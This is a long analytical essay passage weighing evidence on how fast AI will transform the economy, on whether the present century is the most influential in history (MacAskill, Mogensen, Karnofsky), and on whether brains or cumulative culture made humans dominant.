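The question about non-biological intelligence matters less here than the other two, because a machine that designs a new drug has the same effect on the world whether or not philosophers call it intelligent.

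People who expect technological progress to accelerate have made bad predictions by extrapolating from past growth, and so have people who expect it to level off. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and concluded in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's most persistent critic, thinks that growth normally levels off in an S-shaped curve. In 2005 he predicted that internet use would stabilise at around 72 per cent, but in the United States it is now about 92 per cent and still rising.

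Fisher and Severini also claim that belief in inevitable progress influences even cautious arguments. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejects Kurzweil's style of reasoning and relies on surveys of experts to estimate when machines might match people. But many of those experts probably held beliefs like Kurzweil's, so the surveys may only have made those beliefs look scientific. About 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who conducted the surveys, and only 31 per cent of those invited to the more recent survey replied.

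This is a good reason to distrust the dates in Bostrom's book, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, since people can reach a true belief for poor reasons. It also doesn't weaken his comparison with human evolution, because that argument contains no date.

Fisher and Severini say that transformationalists carry a heavy burden of proof, which includes showing that technology will keep progressing exponentially. But a watershed requires only enough progress for machines to take over the work that matters, even if exponential progress doesn't continue indefinitely. Skeptics have a burden of proof too. When Narayanan and Kapoor predict that adaptation will take decades, they assume that the future will resemble the past, and their evidence comes from a few earlier technologies.

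If enough governments and companies think that powerful AI is inevitable, each will want to build it first, and the race may bring it about even if it wasn't inevitable. People who think its arrival is uncertain have more reason to try to influence it.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, gives Fisher and Severini some support. It finds that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often disagree widely about when powerful AI will arrive. This suggests that prior beliefs matter a great deal, but new evidence can still favour one side.

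### What the figures on capability show

The strongest quantitative evidence against a slow transition seems to come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates each model's "time horizon" on tasks that are mostly in software. A time horizon of one hour means that the model completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person an hour.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late that year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR later put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR's January figures implied that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, which is about 17-fold growth a year. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and by Anthropic, which makes Claude, put the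 doubling time at about four months, or eightfold growth a year.

These figures are very uncertain. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. It also says its current tasks cannot reliably measure above 16 hours, so nobody knows how far beyond that the latest models have gone.

A 50 per cent success rate is also too low for most employers, which fits Narayanan's point about reliability. However, the UK AI Security Institute's estimate that task length doubles every 4.2 months is for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. The tasks that AI can do fairly dependably are therefore also getting longer quickly, even if agents have become only slightly more consistent from one attempt to the next.

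None of this refutes Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect capabilities to improve fast and adaptation to lag behind. It counts much more heavily against the view that AI will change little because the systems will soon stop improving. The harder test for Narayanan and Kapoor is whether AI has begun to speed up AI research, because their exception could then apply.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

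In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. The figure needs independent confirmation, because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and has an interest in showing that the AI it sells is useful.

But Anthropic has also found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI, and it has no obvious commercial reason to understate AI's effect. This is consistent with Claude having led 26 per cent of the work. If that share had taken no time at all, and the rest had taken as long as before, the whole would have gone only about 35 per cent faster. Doubling the pace would likewise have required half of the work to take no time.

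Claude may also be leading the parts of research that are easiest to check. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, complain that most tests of AI agents as researchers use narrow tasks with clear measures of success. To test something harder, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors judged that the agents made no substantial progress on the questions.

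Using unpublished papers was a clever way to stop the agents from looking up the answers. But two papers is a very small sample, and the original authors may have undervalued approaches unlike their own. Companies have also released stronger models since. The experiment is reasonable evidence that in mid-2026 agents could be good at engineering without yet being good at research, but we can't infer from it how long that gap will last.

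### What the figures on adoption show

Outside the AI companies, the evidence fits the slow view better. The share of American firms that use AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. At that rate, AI would take almost five more years to reach half of all firms, though adoption may well accelerate, as it has for other technologies. The firms report their own use, but they have less reason than an AI company to exaggerate it.

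A firm can also count as a user without having changed much. According to figures cited in Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. These figures are older than the coding agents of 2026, and use may be heavier now.

The clearest evidence of a bottleneck comes from software. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what appears to be the same research, which followed 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI agents led these developers to write eight times as many lines of code.

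The result is close to what we would expect from dividing the work into deciding, executing and delivering. If execution was a third of the work and became eight times as fast, output would rise by about 41 per cent, compared with the 30 per cent the researchers found. However, a release can contain one small correction or a year's work, so the number of releases is a crude measure of output. Teams may also need several years to learn how to use the extra code.

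Job losses from AI have been smaller than the headlines suggest. New York State asks companies whether AI contributed to their mass layoffs. By late May 2026, only one company had said that it did, and its layoff covered 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers affected in the state. Companies report this themselves and might prefer to blame something else, but Narayanan and Kapoor give evidence that they often prefer to blame AI. In one survey, 59 per cent of American hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes, because it sounds better than a shortage of money.

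AI has still had some effect on jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Federal Reserve economists, who estimate that employment of software engineers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. The slowdown fits the wider finding that employers tend to adjust to AI by hiring fewer people rather than firing the ones they have, which layoff notices would miss.

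### What to expect in the next few years

Experts expect a long delay between AI becoming able to do people's work and actually doing it. Sarma and colleagues, who used language models to write most of their first draft, distinguish technical capability from deployment and wider social change. In the latest large survey they cite, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect such a gap, though not necessarily one of 69 years. The forecasts are unstable. These two dates were 13 and 48 years earlier than in the previous survey, and the wording of a question alone can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. Some leaders of AI companies expect human-level systems within one to four years.

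The two views lead to different expectations for most of these measures:

| Measure | If AI spreads like earlier technologies | If automated research breaks the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | Keep growing, while reliability lags | Keep growing, perhaps faster |
| Pace of AI progress | Rises modestly, because people still choose and judge the research | More than doubles, and then continues to accelerate |
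| Software | Releases grow far more slowly than lines of code | Releases catch up as AI takes over decisions and testing |
| Firms' use of AI | Spreads over many years, with small early gains in productivity | Spreads quickly, with large gains in output |
| Jobs | Change in content faster than they disappear | Disappear quickly as firms stop needing people to supervise AI |

Longer time horizons would fit either view, so they do little to decide between them, although they get most of the attention. If METR's trend continued, with time horizons doubling every four months from 16 hours in March 2026, AI systems would complete two-week tasks half the time by early 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still expect factories, hospitals and courts to take decades to adapt.

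We could learn more from the pace of AI progress. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, suggests looking for systems that materially improve their own training or deployment without human oversight, and for labour markets, schools and laws that are overwhelmed within months instead of adapting within years. Neither has clearly happened. People supervise the research that Claude leads, and most American firms don't yet use AI.

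Sarma and colleagues propose a more precise trigger. They think planners should revise their assumptions about a slow transition if AI systems come to automate more than half of AI research. If the share that Claude leads at Anthropic kept rising by about four percentage points a month, its average pace since February, it would pass 50 per cent around February 2027. One company's rating of its own work would not meet the trigger by itself, especially if people still supervised all of that work. But if the share passed 50 per cent and Anthropic's pace of progress still had not doubled, Narayanan and Kapoor would have strong new evidence that the bottlenecks lie elsewhere.

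## The view that our own time is probably not the most influential

AI could change the world quickly and still leave people alive today with little influence over the long-run future. The most important choices might come centuries later, or we might know too little to make good use of the ones we face now. People who hold this view can accept that very large changes are coming, but they doubt that a given amount of effort does the most good in our own time.

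The debate gets its name from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in 2011 that "We live during the hinge of history." He argued that the world had never changed as fast and that people would soon be able to transform themselves and their successors. If they acted wisely for a few centuries, he thought, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy. In 1984 he had called the next few centuries the most important in human history. In a 2015 talk he suggested that if Earth has the only intelligent life in the observable universe, ours may be the most critical time in the universe's history.

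Parfit gave hardly any arguments for the claim that we live at the hinge of history. William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, describes two pictures of history that could support it. In the first, which the astronomer Carl Sagan called the "time of perils", nuclear weapons and engineered diseases give us the power to destroy ourselves before we have the wisdom to handle it, but the danger eventually passes. In the second, value lock-in, which MacAskill associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whoever controls the first superintelligence, or the superintelligence itself, determines how the rest of the future goes. MacAskill concludes that the hinge claim is unlikely to be true.

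### Influence as a return on spending

MacAskill wanted a definition that would help people decide whether to use their money and time now or save them for later. He measures a time's influence by the expected good a unit of resources can do if spent directly at that time rather than invested. Investing includes buying shares and recruiting more people who want to do good impartially.

Investing money to spend later can be very attractive. A fund that earns 5 per cent a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If its return beats the growth of the world economy by one percentage point, its share of the economy grows sevenfold over that period. Civilisation may last for billions of years, so a delay of two centuries would use up almost none of the future. Someone who cares mainly about the long run should therefore wait, unless today's opportunities are exceptionally good.

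The definition covers what people could do, whether or not they do it. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become, and could have talked him out of politics, was highly influential even if she never tried. Influence also depends on knowledge. A hunter-gatherer might have had a chance to shape the whole human future without any way of knowing it. MacAskill would call that time pivotal but not influential. An AI transition could therefore pass the dependence test even if the people living through it have very little influence in his sense.

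He tests the claim that we are among the most influential people, say the top million, out of the astronomical number who will ever live.

### A very low starting probability

His first argument concerns the prior, the probability we should give the claim before looking at the evidence for it. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from everyone who will ever live. For example, if all you know about yourself is that you live in Scotland, your chance of being among the 100 funniest people there is 100 in 5.4 million.

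The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. At a billion people per century, that would be 10,000 trillion people. If people also settled a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way, there would be about a trillion trillion. The chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential would then be one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. Even if only a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance is one in a hundred million.

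Evidence can overcome a very low prior. The chance of any particular order in a shuffled pack of cards is about 1 in 10^68, but you should still believe the order you see when you deal them. If the cards come out in perfect order, however, you should suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is suspicious in the same way, because bad reasoning is an obvious alternative explanation for why it seems true.

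Suppose that one person in 100 million lives at the most influential time, and that one in a hundred of the others would wrongly conclude that they did. Among 100 million people, about a million would then be mistaken and one would be right. People have made this kind of mistake. Li Si, a philosopher in ancient China, urged his ruler to seize "the one moment in 10,000 ages" and unify the world. Such mistakes can arise because events around us are easy to notice, and because people who want more action against extinction have a motive to exaggerate the danger.

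MacAskill also doubts that informal arguments about future technology could supply strong enough evidence that our time is the most influential. Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten means multiplying the odds by about 10 million, whereas a clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance multiplies them by about three. The trial is a slightly odd comparison, since seeing the order of a shuffled pack of cards supplies a far larger factor, but that observation is reliable and nobody has shown that our judgments about the long-run future are similarly reliable.

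### Mogensen's correction to the prior

Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's claim is different from Parfit's. Parfit's hinge is a time when humanity might die out. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity survives and has a vast future, so anyone who knew it was true would have no reason to worry about extinction this century.

The obvious repair is to claim only that the expected number of future people is vast, which allows for a serious risk of extinction but changes the prior a great deal. If N is the number of people or centuries in history, the right prior is the average of 1/N over the possible histories, not 1 divided by the average N.

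Suppose there are only two possibilities, and we want the chance that a random century is the most influential:

| Possible history | Probability | Number of centuries (N) | 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10% | 100 | 1% |
| Long | 90% | 10 million | 0.00001% |

Average of 1/N = (0.1 × 0.01) + (0.9 × 0.0000001) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

1 ÷ average N = 1 ÷ 9,000,010 ≈ 0.0000001, or 0.00001 per cent

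The correct figure is about 9,000 times higher, because the average of N depends mostly on long histories and the average of 1/N mostly on short ones. The gap is even wider in Mogensen's own example. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation is the last, the prior that we are among the million most influential people from now on is at least ten trillion times higher than one in a million trillion.

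MacAskill could correctly answer that 0.1 per cent is still low, and that the chance remains one in ten million if history turns out to be long. But Mogensen's version is more useful to someone deciding what to do. History may turn out to be short because people failed to prevent a disaster. Those people would have been extremely influential, and a prior that assumes a long future excludes them.

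Counting people from the past doesn't justify returning to the tiny probability. At least 100 billion people have already lived, which alone would put the chance of being among the million most influential at no more than 1 in 100,000. Mogensen replies that nobody can pass money back to the dead, so donors need only compare themselves with people alive now or later. MacAskill also believes that we are already more influential than any earlier generation.

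### Will later people do more good?

MacAskill bases his second, inductive argument on that belief. He argues that influence has risen over time, mainly because knowledge and opportunities have grown, and that we should expect both to keep growing. People who inherit our resources will therefore probably do more good with them than we could.

MacAskill argues that a well-educated European with money to give away in 1600 would have done better to leave it to us. Such a person believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. He knew nothing about the risk from asteroids and could not have done anything about it. He probably also thought that women and people of other races mattered less, and accepted slavery and torture.

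The comparison is closer for 1970, but scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and population ethics became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. We still know little about how well civilisation would recover from a collapse, or how to value a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. If our moral views are as mistaken as those of 1600, our best efforts might do harm. MacAskill points out that Parfit thought non-religious ethics was at a very early stage, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the most influential time is already here.

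Mogensen finds several ambiguities in this argument:

- MacAskill says we should calculate expected good using our own probabilities. But by our lights, people in 1600 may have had excellent opportunities that they didn't recognise.
- He defines influence by what people could do. Bad moral beliefs make people less likely to choose the best option, but the option is still there.
- He counts recruiting altruists as investment, but he seems to count shaping a society's values through religious institutions as direct spending. If investment simply meant giving up benefits now for benefits in the distant future, almost everything done for the long run would be investment.

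Mogensen suggests addressing the problems about belief by asking how much good past people would have done if they had tried. We would use their beliefs to work out what they would have chosen, and our own to judge the results. This preserves most of the comparison with 1600, but it doesn't settle what counts as investment.

He also points out that a donor has to compare spending with investing at the same date. If a coin did one unit of good in 1600 whether its owner spent or invested it, and does a hundred units today either way, the hundredfold rise is no reason to invest.

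Waiting to spend money also makes sense only if later people still have opportunities to use it well. A fund that grows by 5 per cent a year is 1.63 times as large after ten years. If opportunities stay equally good, waiting those ten years is a mistake when the chance that a catastrophe or lock-in removes the opportunities first is more than about 39 per cent. MacAskill accounts for this risk separately, as a discount on the future, so it doesn't affect how influential he considers a time to be. Someone could therefore agree that our time is not the most influential and still have good reason to act now.

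### Karnofsky's case for this century

Karnofsky, by contrast, argues in a series of essays on his blog, Cold Takes, that this may be the most important century. One part of the series is about digital people, such as computer copies of human minds, who might make a stable civilisation across the galaxy possible. Another part, about the limits to growth, doesn't depend on any forecast about AI.

As Karnofsky explains in *This Can't Go On*, an economy that grows by 2 per cent a year doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size (1.02^8200). Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

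Some readers objected that creativity could keep improving life without using more materials. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky (2021) still thinks such growth very unlikely, since it would require changes to human life beyond anything we can imagine. Energy sets an even earlier limit. He cites a calculation that energy use growing by 2.3 per cent a year would equal the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

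Today's growth therefore has to end, through stagnation, collapse, or explosive growth that reaches the limit much sooner. Growth that doubled the economy every year could last at most about 250 years, and growth that doubled it every month about 20. Since growth at today's rate can last only about another 82 centuries, Karnofsky concludes that this century is probably among the 80 or so fastest-growing of all time. It could also be the fastest-growing of all, or the last.

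### This century or the next ten thousand years?

The growth limit is a strong argument that we live in an unusual era, but a weak one that we live in its most important century. Based on the limit alone, the next two centuries are almost as good candidates as this one. Some readers told Karnofsky to raise the subject again in a few thousand years. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, he explains that he tries to think like an observer who is billions of years old, to whom the current level of growth seems to have only just started. That perspective is reasonable for looking at the whole of history, but it is too coarse for a donor choosing between this century and the next.

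MacAskill calls fast growth the strongest argument against his position. When technology advances quickly, people are more likely to come across whichever invention decides the future. If there is even a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth, we should think it at least 10 per cent likely to fall within about 10,000 years of growth like ours. Divided equally among those 100 centuries, that is 0.1 per cent each.

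This probability is still small, but it means that the evidence about AI doesn't need to be nearly as strong. Raising a probability from 0.1 per cent to 10 per cent takes evidence that multiplies the odds by about 110. Reaching 10 per cent from MacAskill's starting point of one in 100 million takes evidence that multiplies them by about 10 million.

He gives similar weight to the fact that everyone still lives on one planet. Today's population is tiny compared with that of a galactic civilisation, and any person can contact almost any other instantly. But he thinks people may stay mostly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years, so this would also be true of a long era. Fast change also has the drawback of making long-term plans harder to carry out.

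The prior probability that our century is the most influential depends heavily on how long people can pass on resources. Few funds could last a million years, so a donor might compare our time only with the next thousand years. If we treat those ten centuries as equally likely to be the most influential, the prior for ours is 10 per cent. MacAskill accepts that this restricted claim is much more plausible. He still doubts it, but over a thousand years his case has to rest mostly on the argument that later people will know more.

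Nobody knows how many transitions as large as AI might follow. An economy growing at 2 per cent a year would reach Karnofsky's limit after about 234 doublings. By Hanson's estimates, the foraging and farming economies each doubled about eight or nine times before the next growth mode took over. If each future mode also lasted eight or nine doublings, 25 to 30 of them would fit before the limit.

But the later transitions might all arrive almost together. If AI made the economy double every 16 days, nine doublings would take less than five months. If each later growth mode were more than a hundred times faster than the one before, all the later modes together would take about a day. No real economy could grow this way, but the example shows that the number of later transitions matters less than their timing. If AI-driven growth stalled early and five equally important transitions were spread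 over thousands of years, AI would have only a one-in-five chance of being the most influential. If they all came within a few decades, the people who live through the arrival of AI would face most of them.

### MacAskill's change of mind

MacAskill has moved a long way towards the opposite view since writing his paper. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded, that he had been informally comparing the outside view, on which our time is probably not special, with the inside view, which looks at how particular changes work. He thought the inside view had done better on the spread of the coronavirus in early 2020, the growth of solar power and progress in AI.

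This bears on his suspicion that anyone who believes in the hinge has reasoned badly. If people who reason in detail about technology keep getting the right answers, their conclusions deserve more trust. But he admits that he should have run the comparison more formally, and that superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, don't share many of his views. The successful predictions also came true within a few years, so they are weak evidence about whether the same people can judge what will matter in a million years.

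He also gave 80,000 Hours a reason why the next five or ten years could be special. Investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once, so he expects unusually fast progress towards human-level AI while that growth lasts. Unlike the growth limit, this argument applies specifically to our own time. But it covers only when AI is likely to advance, and other arguments are needed to show that its effects will last.

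In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought estimates that events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty, measured as variance, in how valuable the future will be. He attributes most of that third to developments other than human extinction or AI taking control, such as institutions that AI systems enforce indefinitely.

A third is an enormous share for one century out of a possible ten million. A later century could still settle more, but only by resolving over half of the remaining two-thirds. The estimate does not measure influence in MacAskill's original sense, because events can settle the future without giving donors a good way to affect the result. He does not appear to have published a new probability for the hinge claim.

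MacAskill's old reasons for waiting still appear in his recent work, applied to much shorter periods. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note he wrote with Mia Taylor, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. If that continued, its resources would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035, and its members would also understand the problems better.

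The note concludes that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably do the most good if automation comes within two to ten years, while efforts to improve a future without a takeover do the most good if automation takes longer than ten years. It recommends that skilled researchers who can start immediately focus on the earlier dates, and that donors focus on 2035 rather than 2027, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well quickly.

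## Whether brains or culture made humans dominant

The comparison between superintelligence and the emergence of humans depends on why humans came to dominate the Earth. Bostrom credits their ingenious brains, but people's abilities also depend on language, tools and knowledge inherited from earlier generations. If humans succeeded mainly because of this inheritance, a machine might need more than intelligence to match their success.

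Our species has always had large brains, but it spent roughly 96 per cent of its existence without farms, cities or writing. This long delay before farming is a good reason to doubt that brains were enough. Something else must explain the change, but it need not have been culture, since foragers had culture too. Climate is another candidate. *Expanding the causal menu* describes cycles of warming and cooling that peaked over the last several hundred thousand years and would often have made food harder to find.

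### The case for culture

The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson have developed the main rival to the view that individual intelligence made humans dominant. They argue that people succeed because they learn from each other so well that useful knowledge builds up over generations. This cumulative culture eventually contains techniques that nobody could have invented alone.

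Henrich and his co-author Richard McElreath give the example of Robert Burke, who led an expedition across Australia in 1860. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* retells how Burke's party failed to learn to live in the desert, despite having advanced technology and spending a long time there. Burke died where Aboriginal people had lived for many generations.

The story shows that intelligent adults can't quickly replace local knowledge by thinking hard. It doesn't show that intelligence was unimportant, because somebody had to make each discovery that the local people passed on.

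### A larger primate brain

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates the number of neurons in a brain by dissolving the tissue and counting cell nuclei in small samples of the resulting liquid. The usual figure for a human brain is about 86 billion neurons. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* compares this with an estimated 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas. The mathematician Alain Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that nobody can properly justify the human figure and that the true number may be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. Even 61 billion is more than twice the estimate for chimpanzees, which may be just as uncertain.

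A large total number of neurons is not enough. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human average. But 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex, which is responsible for much of perception and reasoning, had only 5.6 billion. The human cortex has about 16 billion, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, although the averages in three studies ranged from 10 to 21 billion.

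Apart from its size, the human brain looks fairly ordinary for a primate's. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* finds that it has the mass and proportions expected of a primate brain with that many neurons. This supports Bostrom's premise that small biological changes separated humans from other apes, since evolution seems to have enlarged an existing design. But a neuron count can't show whether the extra neurons make people better at solving problems alone or better at learning from each other.

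### Children, apes and a puzzle box

Researchers have tried to separate these two abilities by testing children and apes. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but had not started school. The children should have done better on all the tasks if humans simply had more general intelligence, but mainly on the social ones if humans had evolved special skills for learning from others.

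| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone else do it | 86% | 10% | 7% |

These results fit the cultural account well. Herrmann and colleagues think children use their early social skills to acquire most of the other abilities that distinguish human adults from apes.

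However, the experiment compares toddlers with chimpanzees whose average age was ten. Human brains keep developing long after that age, so an advantage in general intelligence could appear later. Learning by watching also made up a third of the social score but involved only three trials. Without it, the social gap between children and chimpanzees shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20. Herrmann and colleagues note that the children did better on some physical tasks, such as working out from a noise which cup held the reward. They accept that humans might specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

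Earlier studies found that dogs did better than chimpanzees on social tasks but worse on physical ones. Dogs have not built up technology, so skill at reading people can't be enough to produce it.

Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, tested whether groups could build on their own discoveries. They gave a three-stage puzzle box to groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, and children aged three or four. Sliding a door released a small reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best one. The animals received carrot, then apple, then grapes, and the children received increasingly attractive stickers.

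| | Children | Chimpanzees | Capuchins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 35 | 33 | 22 in one year, 18 in the next |
| Time each group had with the box | 2.5 hours | 30 hours | 53 hours |
| Reached the second stage only | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Reached the third stage | 15 | 1 | 0 |

Dean and colleagues also trained one female in each of four further groups of chimpanzees to solve the whole box, but her example helped the others in her group very little. The children taught each other 23 times, with instructions such as which button to push, and gave away 215 of their rewards, while the animals did neither. All 15 children who reached the third stage had copied others, received instruction or been given a reward, while seven of the eight who didn't solve even the first stage had no such help.

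Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity made cumulative culture possible. They also checked whether animals failed because they were satisfied with the easy reward, because others stole their food or because dominant animals monopolised the box, and found little support for any of these.

But they never tested children alone. Later researchers did, in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, and found that children could reach the final stage without social support. The species still differ greatly, but part of the reason may be that young children are better at solving this kind of problem by themselves. Victoria Horner, who studies chimpanzees, raised another difficulty in National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*. She wondered whether the children would have been so generous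 if they had been working for sweets instead of stickers.

### What is unusual about human culture

Newer evidence makes it harder to defend Dean and colleagues' claim that no animal tradition had clearly become more complex over time. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) reports that humpback whale songs spread between groups and grow more complex. Chimpanzees have been learning to use tools for thousands of years, perhaps millions. A young leafcutter ant queen starts her own colony with a mouthful of her mother's fungus, and over millions of years the fungus that ants pass on this way has become genetically different from its wild relatives.

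Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, compared human culture with animal cultures and with other ways parents influence their offspring without changing their genes. They conclude that other species also accumulate changes and pass them on accurately, but that animal traditions improve for a while and then stop, while human culture doesn't seem to reach a limit.

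Thomas Morgan suggests that the limit lies in how animals think, and that they may be unable to imagine elaborate sequences of actions. To make breakfast for his sons, for example, he has to collect the equipment, cook the ingredients in the right order and serve the result, and each of these jobs contains smaller steps.

A fairly small improvement in one mental ability could give a species far more to discover and teach. For example, an animal that can choose among ten actions at each step has 1,000 possible sequences to explore if it can keep track of three steps, but ten billion if it can keep track of ten.

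Morgan and Feldman's explanation is still a hypothesis, but it would bring the two accounts closer together, because ideas would accumulate through culture while a feature of individual minds would determine whether they could keep accumulating. It would also weaken the comparison with AI in one respect. If humans can already pass on an unlimited range of ideas, machines can't repeat the change from a limited culture to an unlimited one. They could only explore the same range faster or more thoroughly.

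### Do larger populations have better tools?

If people succeed by accumulating knowledge, the number of people who share it might matter as much as how clever they are. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, tested this idea on Tasmania, one of the isolated regions that Kremer compared. He argues that over about 8,000 years Tasmanian societies lost valuable technologies, probably including bone tools, fishing spears, nets, boomerangs and cold-weather clothing.

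In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few do better by luck or experiment, and a larger population is more likely to contain someone who does. The average level of skill changes in each generation by:

Change in skill = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

Here α measures how far a typical learner falls short, β measures how much learners vary, and N is the number of people who learn from each other. If α is 8 and β is 1, skill falls by about 0.5 units per generation in a population of 1,000 and rises by about 0.9 in a population of 4,000. It stays constant at about 1,700 people. A small society could therefore lose a difficult skill even if its members were as intelligent as everyone else.

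The historical evidence is mixed. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, counted the types of fishing and shellfish-gathering tools in ten Pacific island societies around the time of early European contact. The number ranged from 13 in Malekula to 71 in Hawaii, and islands with small populations had fewer and simpler tools. But the sample is small, and *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* argues that the data from Oceania and Tasmania do not support Henrich's model.

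A larger study, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, looked at 40 small groups that produced their own food. Population size accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in how many tools they had and 39 per cent of the variation in the total number of parts. Among hunter-gatherers, however, several surveys have found that the risk of running out of food predicts the complexity of tools better than population size does. *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a review in which more than two-thirds of tests failed to support the population hypothesis. Since people were hunter-gatherers for most of our species' existence, these results are a serious problem for the claim that population size explains the long delay.

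*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) also rejects Henrich's reading of Tasmania. The islanders lost simple bone tools but kept making more complex things, including stone tools, clothes and canoes. People may also stop making a tool because they no longer need it. Defenders of the hypothesis reply that Vaesen and colleagues ignored other evidence that larger populations innovate more.

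Laboratory studies don't settle the matter either. A review of experiments, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, reports that cumulative improvement is more likely in larger or partly connected groups, and when people can teach or talk to each other. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people made paper planes that flew further over successive rounds when they could learn from one earlier plane, but not when they could learn from two or four. The extra examples may have overwhelmed their working memory.

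These findings leave the effect of population size uncertain, but they do little to weaken the broader case for culture, because Tasmanian canoe-builders learned their craft from other people regardless of how large the population was.

### How brains and culture could have grown together

Brains and culture can both help explain human dominance. Many researchers now think that each drove the growth of the other, an idea known as the cultural intelligence or cumulative cultural brain hypothesis. Once a group has useful skills to pass on, individuals who learn quickly gain more from living in it, so natural selection favours brains that are better at learning. Those brains can hold and improve on more knowledge, which makes the ability to learn even more valuable.

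A runaway process of this kind could explain why large brains evolved despite such serious disadvantages. According to *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?*, human brains roughly tripled in size over the last few million years, and mothers needed disadvantageous changes to the pelvis to give birth to babies with large heads. But the paper also discusses a rival process, in which people needed ever larger brains to outwit each other. This would also make brains grow rapidly, even if useful knowledge did not accumulate.

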